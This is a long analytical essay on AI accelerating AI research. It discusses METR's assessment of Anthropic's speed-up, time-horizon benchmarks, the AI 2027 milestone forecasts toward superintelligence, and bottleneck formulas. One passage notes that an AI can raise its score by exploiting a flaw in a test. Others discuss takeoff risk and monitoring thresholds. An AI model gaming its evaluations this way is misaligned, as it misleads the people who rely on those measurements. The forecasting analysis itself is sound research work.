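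An AI can greatly speed up research before it is any good at choosing what to study. Suppose planning takes a share *p* of the time a project needs, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster. If the steps follow one another, the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{p + (1-p)/s}$$

If planning takes 10% of a project's time and the rest of the work becomes ten times faster, the project finishes 5.3 times as fast, and planning takes up more than half of its new duration. However fast the other work becomes, the total speed-up can't exceed tenfold until planning also gets faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks in this way, and says computing power may also limit progress more as other obstacles disappear.

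### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

OpenAI's figures show agents doing more work, but that doesn't necessarily mean models are improving faster. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the improvement directly by studying Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

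Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic progress, internal surveys, and documents on work AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that quotes the findings at length, reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

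Much of the evidence that progress had sped up came from models the public couldn't use. A chart of only the released models could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and otherwise steady progress. Adding the unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend.

METR judged that, overall, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR credited about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

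Infobae also lists METR's doubts about its own calculation. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress during the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration. But the estimate could be too low as a forecast if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

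OpenAI's own index shows a smaller change. According to the ixbt.com article, the company's leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's estimate for the period since late 2024 was 14. That is 17% faster, but the two figures come from different organisations and cover overlapping periods, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own earlier record.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

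In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 had been half as high.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's. But the two figures could both be right. If AI makes part of the research process 12 times faster and leaves about 45% of it unchanged, the formula above gives an overall doubling. Waiting for models to train could account for some of that 45%.

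The amount of code gives a different estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. If agents used 80 lines where a person would use ten, the amount of merged code would rise eightfold with no increase in research.

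Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by working with people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

### The missing evidence

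Outsiders can't check much of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the non-public evidence.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other companies accelerate too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. His argument is reasonable if the missing details would show other companies how to speed up, but outsiders can't judge whether they would.

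Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that the company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. A small difference in the estimated speedup can therefore affect whether those protections are due. In its August risk report, which is disputed, Anthropic said it had not yet reached a factor of two.

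Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. It thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public report had understated the acceleration.

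The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. A company that must strengthen its security before crossing a threshold would be sensible to act when the estimate gets close.

### Time horizons

METR also compares models by their *time horizon*, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model itself may finish such a task in minutes.

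*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated the measurements with longer and harder tasks. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public model had reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

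METR needed the harder tasks because the best models were solving too many of the old ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. With a range that wide, an apparent jump between two models may be mostly chance.

The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could apparently complete a day's programming that someone had specified but not design a useful test. Designing a test requires something close to research taste, because the designer has to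 decide what is worth measuring and whether anyone would learn something new from the result.

### Naam on benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do inside an AI laboratory. He used data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff gave to AI. He estimates that the real time horizon at 80% reliability is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

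METR had acknowledged much of this before Naam wrote. METR explains that the people who set its task times were skilled but new to each project. An employee who already knows the code may finish much sooner, and Naam notes that METR estimated the difference at up to tenfold. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day of work.

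Nathan Witkin had made a related objection in *Against the METR graph*. He calls the tasks contrived and the human sample small and biased, and thinks we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He draws on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from ordinary work. For example, they involve no other agents, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. These are good reasons not to apply the chart to a hospital or a law firm, but weaker reasons not to use it to judge whether AI can help with programming at an AI company.

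The size of Naam's gap depends heavily on the reliability level he chose. At about 50% reliability, OpenAI's agents could handle tasks of two to four hours, while the best public model in METR's tests could handle 27-hour tasks. The difference between a newcomer and an experienced employee might explain this roughly tenfold gap.

The gap is much wider at 80% because success at OpenAI falls so slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task reduced success by only 11 percentage points, from 46% to 35%. If the same slope held for shorter tasks, a three-hour task would have to be halved about three times, to a little over 20 minutes, for success to reach 80%. Mertens and colleagues found an even gentler slope in office work. In both cases, agents can fail at short tasks for reasons mostly unrelated to length, such as an unclear request. A manager can use an 80% time horizon to judge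 how far to trust an agent whose work nobody checks, but it is a poorer guide to how much agents help researchers who can discard the failures.

Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. But a rough extrapolation from OpenAI's March and October figures suggests that the length of task its agents could finish 46% of the time doubled every three to five months, about as fast as METR's time horizons. Agents seem to have been improving quickly at long tasks but to have been slower to become dependable at short ones.

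Whether the gap is constant or growing affects forecasts of takeoff. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate, so real work would lag the benchmarks by about that long. If the gap keeps growing, forecasts based on benchmarks will be too early by an increasing margin.

### Was it only more computing power?

A company that spends far more on research should make faster progress even if AI contributes nothing. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, but did not determine how much came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic was behind its rivals and that much of its acceleration in the public record came from catching up.

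METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was still growing at its old rate, which helped explain why progress continued but not why it had doubled in speed. According to Rodriguez, METR reasoned that a burst of hiring, a large supply of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

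This answers only the simplest version of the objection. Research spending includes much more than computing power for training. Some of it pays for the agents themselves, so an economist might count as extra spending what METR counts as help from AI. The redactions make it hard to separate the two. The doubling is reasonably well supported, and AI probably caused a good part of it, but the 80% figure rests largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

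Even if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast, that also falls short of the self-sustaining loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which progress would keep accelerating indefinitely. They estimate that such a loop would require AI to raise research productivity considerably more than it did in September.

### Self-improvement before research taste

In this case, partial self-improvement came before AI was good at research taste and high-level planning. Agents sped up the building and running of experiments while people still supplied most of the main ideas, and the best models couldn't design a test that METR found useful. At least one OpenAI researcher did credit an agent with important ideas. But the general order is clearer here than in most evidence about language models, because the researchers' accounts, the records of what they delegated and METR's tests all support it.

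In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. METR also thought Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

"Self-improvement" still has no single arrival date:

| Threshold | Date | Who set or judged it |
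|---|---|---|
| AI doubles Anthropic's rate of progress | Possibly by July 2026 | Anthropic set it; METR judged it |
| Automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| "High" rating for self-improvement in a public OpenAI model | November 2026 | OpenAI |
| Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 | OpenAI |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the "High" rating, and InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes the category as the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

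This order supports Christiano's prediction that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement. It also suggests that the overhang is smaller than if the agents' engineering skill had gone unused until they acquired research taste, because companies used that skill as soon as it was useful. If agents learn to choose good research directions, the laboratories will already be using them for much of the other work, and the gain will come from removing human planning as a bottleneck.

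## AI 2027: a forecast built on successive milestones

The best-known attempt to put dates on a sequence of AI milestones is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a research group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A fictional company automates coding, then the rest of AI research, and nine months after automating coding it has an AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. The group later moved its own forecasts several years further off, but in November 2026 it returned them to 2027.

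The scenario's timing never exactly matched the group's forecasts. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. The most likely year can come before the median. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 15% each, and spread the other 50% over later decades. For that person, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total chance of arrival reaches 50% only at the end of 2029.

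### Four milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) provides the calculations behind the scenario's ending. It assumes that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training then stops growing, and estimates how long the other three milestones would take.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Median date | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up of AI progress |
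|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

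The first three milestones also require the company to be able to run 30 AI agents for every human researcher it has, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best person.

"Human-only time" is how long the company's researchers would take to reach the next milestone without AI help and with a fixed supply of computers. A speed-up of 5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

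### Turning years into months

The simplest way to estimate the first gap is to divide four years of human work by five, which gives about ten months. But the AI improves along the way, so by the end of the gap the speed-up has risen to 25. If it rises by the same percentage with each equal portion of the work, the time needed is

$$T = H \times \frac{1/m_1 - 1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

where *H* is the human-only time and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the speed-ups at the start and end. For the first gap this gives 4 × (0.2 − 0.04)/1.61, or 0.40 years, which is nearly five months. The published median is slightly shorter, 0.3 years, because Kokotajlo and Lifland also allowed a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR.

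By the same formula, 19 years of human research take about three and a half months and 95 years take about eight weeks. The step that would take people longest takes the least calendar time, and 118 years of human research fit into about ten months.

These medians are very uncertain. For the last gap, the 80% range for human-only time is 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence is June 2027 to after 2100. Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a longer estimate of 0.55 years for the first gap.

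### Where the speed-ups came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They got the research figure by multiplying several smaller gains. For example, concentrating computing power on the most urgent project might speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times, and catching bugs before they spoil an experiment might speed it up by 1.2 to 2 times. The product was 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

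The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for a SAR. They thought this was too high and relied on two other estimates, 26 and 24, drawn partly from small surveys of AI researchers. Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, so their close agreement is less impressive. They acknowledge that getting 417 from this method is also a reason to doubt the earlier figure of 5.

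The 19-year figure depends on a similar series of guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it would take ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and another five to match the best, which increases the total by half, from 10 years to 15. They defined a superintelligent researcher as ahead of the best by twice the gap between the best and the median, so the total must increase by half two more times, to nearly 34 years, or 19 more than the first 15. If the step from the median researcher to the best took ten years instead of five, the next step would take 60 years instead of 19.

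### What the definitions settle

Most of the order in the table follows from the definitions. Coding is part of AI research, so an AI that can do the whole job must be able to do the coding. An AI that vastly surpasses people at every cognitive task must also vastly surpass them at AI research. The milestones could arrive together, but not in reverse order. If AI systems pass them in this order, that won't be evidence that capabilities in general have a fixed order.

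The forecast makes predictions about the gaps between milestones, including whether there is any gap between coding and the rest of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that there is no gap and a 25% chance that closing it would require only new training exercises, which people could build in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that it would require exercises that use far more computing power, and a 30% chance that it would require a scientific discovery, such as a way to learn from less data. They thought either of these would take people about five years.

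AI 2027 also predicted that AI would master AI research before most other work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI had argued that AI research needs so many different abilities that it might be automated after general labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that companies have strong reasons to automate their own research first and plenty of data for doing so. So far, evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic supports their view on coding but is inconclusive about the rest of AI research.

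The group's later forecasts use a milestone called Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is an AI that matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In practice, the group counts an AI as TED-AI if it could automate 95% of the jobs that Americans can do remotely. AI research could in principle be among the remaining 5%, so the definitions don't guarantee that a SAR comes first.

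### The move to the 2030s

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its method with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has three stages. AI first takes over coding, then acquires research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

Little had happened in the world to justify a five-year delay. The group said that most of the change came from better modelling:

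- About two years came from reducing the help expected from AI before it fully automates coding. The old model made no proper allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated the help from intermediate systems.
- About one year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from changes to other settings, partly because time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

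The new model also made takeoff slower. The old one summarised the strength of the improvement loop in a number, *r*. Whenever the total research done so far doubled, the AI's speed-up doubled *r* times. Each new doubling of the speed-up therefore needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the last, but the AI does that research twice as fast. The time for one doubling, divided by the time for the previous one, is

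$$b = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

If *r* is above 1, then *b* is below 1, and each doubling takes less time than the last. In the old model, *b* was about 0.7. In the new model's median case, improvements in research taste alone give a *b* of 1.2.

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months with a *b* of 0.7 and 13 years with a *b* of 1.2. The new model gave a 38% chance of *b* being below 1, so it did not rule out a fast takeoff.

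### Why research taste matters so much

In the new model, the main source of a possible takeoff is research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month, and five of them produce something useful. Once coding is fast enough to keep the computers busy, faster coding adds little. Choosing better experiments could raise the number of useful results from five to fifteen with the same computing power.

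Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was about six times as fast, with a factor of 3.25 coming from better choice of experiments. Eight people is a very small sample for a number that affects the whole forecast. For example, the 250-fold speed-up for a superintelligent researcher comes from multiplying 25 by 3.25 twice and rounding.

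How quickly AI will gain research taste is harder to estimate. In 2025 the AI Futures Project looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other tasks. This took 50 years in chess and three in image recognition, so the past is only a rough guide.

By August 2026 there was some direct evidence about AI models' research taste. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Lifland's estimate of how quickly taste improves rose by about 10%. But METR later found that the best models couldn't design a useful new test of AI. Both results could be right if predicting how an experiment will turn out is easier than thinking of one worth running.

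### Back to 2027

The forecast dates had already started to move earlier when METR's study came out. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder* from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is slightly easier than the superhuman coder. A company has reached it when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

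The group also checked its scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's roughly nine-month takeoff would have stretched from late 2027 to mid-2029. More data raised the estimate to about 75% by July.

The August update changed the main method again. The model had used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding, but nobody knew what time horizon a fully automated coder would need. The group now preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put this at 2, expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and placed the automated coder at an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes

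$$\log_2 19 \approx 4.25 \text{ doublings}$$

or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 would delay the date by less than four months. Cutting the doubling time to 3.6 months, the figure suggested by Anthropic's staff surveys, would bring it forward by about six. For this forecast, the exact definition of the milestone matters less than the growth rate.

Two other methods, one of which extrapolated AI companies' revenue, gave Kokotajlo much the same answer. He found this somewhat reassuring, although he had chosen the settings for all three methods. According to the update, he and his colleagues may have unconsciously favoured settings that fitted their existing views.

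METR's assessment of Anthropic then moved the dates much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. They tried several ways of estimating when a SAR would arrive:

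| Method | Estimated arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI increases their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift from each extra point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
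| Run the full model, keeping only results with a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that a SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a post of his that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes.

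Most of the five methods depend on data from Anthropic, so they provide less independent support than five separate methods would. The full model's date also depends on how much AI was speeding up progress earlier in the year. If AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May, the factor rose to 1.7 more slowly than in most of the simulations that reached that level, and the model gives a later date.

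In November, Lifland and colleagues described AI's acceleration of research as five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though in August they had judged actual progress to be slower than in the story. Some of that reversal comes from changing the measure, because the August comparison combined many quantities, including public interest in AI, while the November one used only the research speedup.

The definition of a SAR in use in November 2026 is also weaker than the one from April 2025. The original required an AI to do the best researcher's job 30 times as fast and in 30 times as many copies. Since December 2025, a SAR has only had to match the productivity of a project whose researchers are all as good as its best one. A SAR in 2027 would therefore not fully confirm the original forecast date, because it might still fall far short of the original definition.

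### From AI research to everything else

The first criticism of the November update was about the step from SAR to TED-AI. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) pointed out that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Many people who expect a slow takeoff accept that AI will automate AI research but think progress elsewhere will depend on outside factors, such as collecting data. A SAR can test a new training method on the company's own computers, but it can't test a new medical treatment that way.

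The forecasters' argument for this step is that many research skills would transfer to other tasks. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that extending an AI's superhuman ability from research to every cognitive task would therefore take only about half the improvement needed to go from a SAR to a superintelligent researcher. The AI Futures Project later called the model's conversion of research ability into general ability "very rough", and Tadepalli is right that this conversion can't be tested with evidence from Anthropic. The 35–65% for TED-AI therefore deserves less confidence than the forecast for a SAR.

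Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and thought some people were overreacting to the METR report. Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, was more alarmed. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or a government will be overthrown. He had long been the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, so his view shows that someone can expect weak versions of each ability to come first and still expect the whole process to happen soon. Mother Jones reports that most people in AI safety thought such extreme risks were more likely a few years away.

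### Other ways to divide up a takeoff

Tom Davidson's 2023 model replaces named milestones with a continuous scale, from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. It estimates how much more computing power and algorithmic progress are needed to get from one end to the other, and how much partial automation speeds this up. This avoids having to pick one crucial ability, but it gives less detail about what AI can do at any given moment. For example, two systems could both manage 80% of tasks even if only one of them could choose good experiments.

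Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. By December 2025, newer figures for computing power and algorithms had brought its median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project. Davidson and the group also disagreed about the strength of the software loop. He estimated *r* at 2 in 2022 and later at 1.2, which would make each doubling take about 89% as long as the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate in 2025 was 4, which would make it about 59%. They thought he gave too little weight to improvements that let AI do things older methods could not do with any amount of computing power.

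In April 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed milestones based on what would happen if humans were removed from the work. These are easier to relate to a real company than a list of skills would be. If every human researcher left, AI research might stop, continue at a tenth of its old speed or hardly slow down at all, and each outcome would indicate a different degree of automation. The AI Futures Project uses a similar test to define its automated coder. Such tests don't require AI to learn skills in any particular order, because an AI that is poor at one part of the job might make up for it in another.

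Forethought, a research organisation, divides takeoff into three loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software, in the second it designs better chips, and in the third it helps to produce more chips. The loops work at different speeds. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but a better chip has to be manufactured, and more chips may require new factories. The April 2025 forecast covered only the software loop. In December Lifland estimated a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years. He had raised this from the model's 43%, mainly because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

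In the *AI 2027* forecast, superintelligence is delayed if progress from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one takes decades. Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, sets out four paths beyond human level. Having several paths makes a forecast less dependent on any one step, because AI could stall on one path and still advance on another. The order in which capabilities arrive could then depend on which path succeeds.

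### Is the loop strong enough?

Naam argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop was 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. That same month, Cunningham and colleagues also concluded that the loop was too weak, but by a much smaller margin.

The best reply to Naam is that the loop has been getting stronger. If its strength doubled every five months, the rate Kokotajlo expects for coding uplift, it would make up a fivefold shortfall in about a year and a tenfold one in about 17 months. So even if Naam is right about September 2026, the loop could sustain itself by early 2028.

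That calculation assumes the growth continues. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives some reason to doubt this, because it found that OpenAI's agents were becoming reliable more slowly than *AI 2027* implied. If AI's usefulness in research depends on that kind of reliability, the loop will strengthen more slowly than coding uplift suggests.

A takeoff could also happen without a self-sustaining loop. In the December 2025 model's median case, research taste alone was too weak to make each doubling faster than the last, but growing computing power and better coding still sustained progress. Lifland's estimate of a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder came from the same analysis. Unlike a self-sustaining takeoff, this kind would slow if companies stopped buying more chips.

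## How a late capability or a deliberate pause changes the date

The AI Futures Project's forecasts treat research taste as a single skill that improves at one rate. *AI Takeoff* (Ron Bodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model by splitting the skill in two and assuming that AI learns one half much more slowly. That assumption alone delayed the projected arrival of TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029.

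### The half of research taste that is hard to check

Bodkin's model, which he built with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, divides research into three steps. A laboratory first runs small experiments, whose quality depends on judgement. It then tries the best result at full scale. *Transfer* is the share of the small-scale gain that appears in measurements at full scale. The last step is producing real value, such as a model that people find more useful, and *validity* is how well the measurements reflect that value.

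Suppose a new training method raises a small model's test score by 10 points. If 80% of that gain carries over to a large model, the large model's score rises by 8 points. If only half of those 8 points reflect a real improvement, the real improvement is 4 points. It would be 5 points if the small model's full gain carried over, or 8 if all of the large model's gain were real.

A laboratory can check transfer by training the large model and scoring it, so an AI gets regular feedback on its guesses. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI could improve very quickly at this kind of work. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his comparison with mathematics, where models went from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

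AI companies get much less feedback on validity. An AI can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, and the company may find out only when customers complain. Bodkin cites Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI, who argues that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will appear only once AI is used throughout the economy.

The 2026 results on research taste fit this division fairly well. Claude Opus 5 matched experts where answers could be checked, but the best models METR tested couldn't design a useful new test of AI.

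The model measures taste in *standard deviations* (SD), a unit based on how widely people differ. On a bell curve, someone 1 SD above average is better than about 84% of the group, and someone 3 SD above is better than about 99.9%. The AI Futures Project sets the rise in AI's taste at 3 SD for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin kept that rate for transfer but used 0.5 SD for validity, so validity needs six years of such progress to gain what transfer gains in one.

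One calendar year can contain several years' worth of research at the 2025 pace. If research runs three times as fast as it did in 2025, validity improves by 1.5 SD in twelve months. This helps explain why the wait for TED-AI grows less than fourfold when validity improves only a sixth as fast. Counting from November 2026, when Bodkin published the model, the wait rises from 7 months to 27.

When both halves improve by 3 SD a year, Bodkin's date is within a month of the AI Futures Project's median. His other changes therefore matter little, and the delay comes almost entirely from the figure of 0.5, which is an assumption. METR's tests suggest that validity is behind, but they don't show how fast it is catching up.

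Bodkin also assumes that computing power multiplies by about 2.8 each year, whatever happens to AI progress. He thinks this is reasonable over about two years unless markets crash. At that rate, the industry would have more than five times as much computing power when the late skill arrived in February 2029 as it had in June 2027.

The February 2029 date includes no deliberate slowdown. In the model, researchers divide their time between implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents. Bodkin considers a rule that humans must understand the work and take responsibility for it, which would give researchers more to do. If checking the work took 5% of a project's time before AI, and people still had to do it at their old speed while agents did everything else 50 times as fast, the project would run about 14 times as fast, and at most 20 times as fast even with infinitely fast agents.

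A rule like this has much the same effect as a missing capability, but the people who made it can decide when it ends. They could also weaken its effect without repealing it, by giving reviewers better tools.

### How one slow part limits the whole

The oversight example, like the earlier one about human planning, is a case of a general bottleneck formula. If the parts of a project follow one another, and AI makes part *i*, which took a share *f*<sub>i</sub> of the original time, *s*<sub>i</sub> times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

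$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i/s_i}$$

Suppose AI does 70% of the work in AI research 20 times as fast as humans, while the other 30% stays at human speed. A project then takes 0.3 + 0.7/20 = 0.335 of its old time, so research runs about 3 times as fast. If the AI improves until it does its 70% a hundred times as fast as humans, the project takes 0.307 of its old time, and research runs about 3.3 times as fast. Making the AI five times faster at its share of the work has sped up research as a whole by only 9%.

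If AI learns to do the last 30% of research work when it does the rest at 20 times human speed, research goes from 3 times to 20 times as fast, roughly a sevenfold jump. If it learns only after the rest has reached 100 times human speed, research goes from 3.3 times to 100 times as fast, a 31-fold jump. The unused speed is called an overhang, and it grows while the last skill is missing.

For a jump that large, the last skill has to arrive at full strength. Weaker versions would spread the gain over several steps:

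| Speed of the slow 30% | Speed of research as a whole |
|---|---|
| Human speed | 3.3 times |
| 3 times | 9.3 times |
| 10 times | 27 times |
| 100 times | 100 times |

This is closer to what Christiano expects, though each step makes research roughly three times as fast or more. Whether it counts as gradual depends on how many months the steps take.

When the last skill arrives late, the steeper takeoff that follows makes up some of the lost time. Suppose superintelligence is 20 years of human-speed research away. AI starts out doing the easy 70% of that research at 20 times human speed, and this speed doubles every five months, the rate Kokotajlo expected for coding uplift. If the last skill arrived today and kept pace with the rest, the research would take about seven months.

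Now suppose the last skill arrives after nearly 12 months, when the other skills have reached 100 times human speed. Research runs at only about 3 times human speed until then, but the remaining work takes less than two months. Superintelligence arrives about 13 months from now instead of seven. A delay of almost a year in the last skill therefore postpones superintelligence by only six months, and people have less than two months to respond after the skill arrives.

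This example assumes that the easy parts keep improving on schedule while research as a whole is slow. If improving them depends on the delayed research, the overhang will be smaller and more of the delay will remain.

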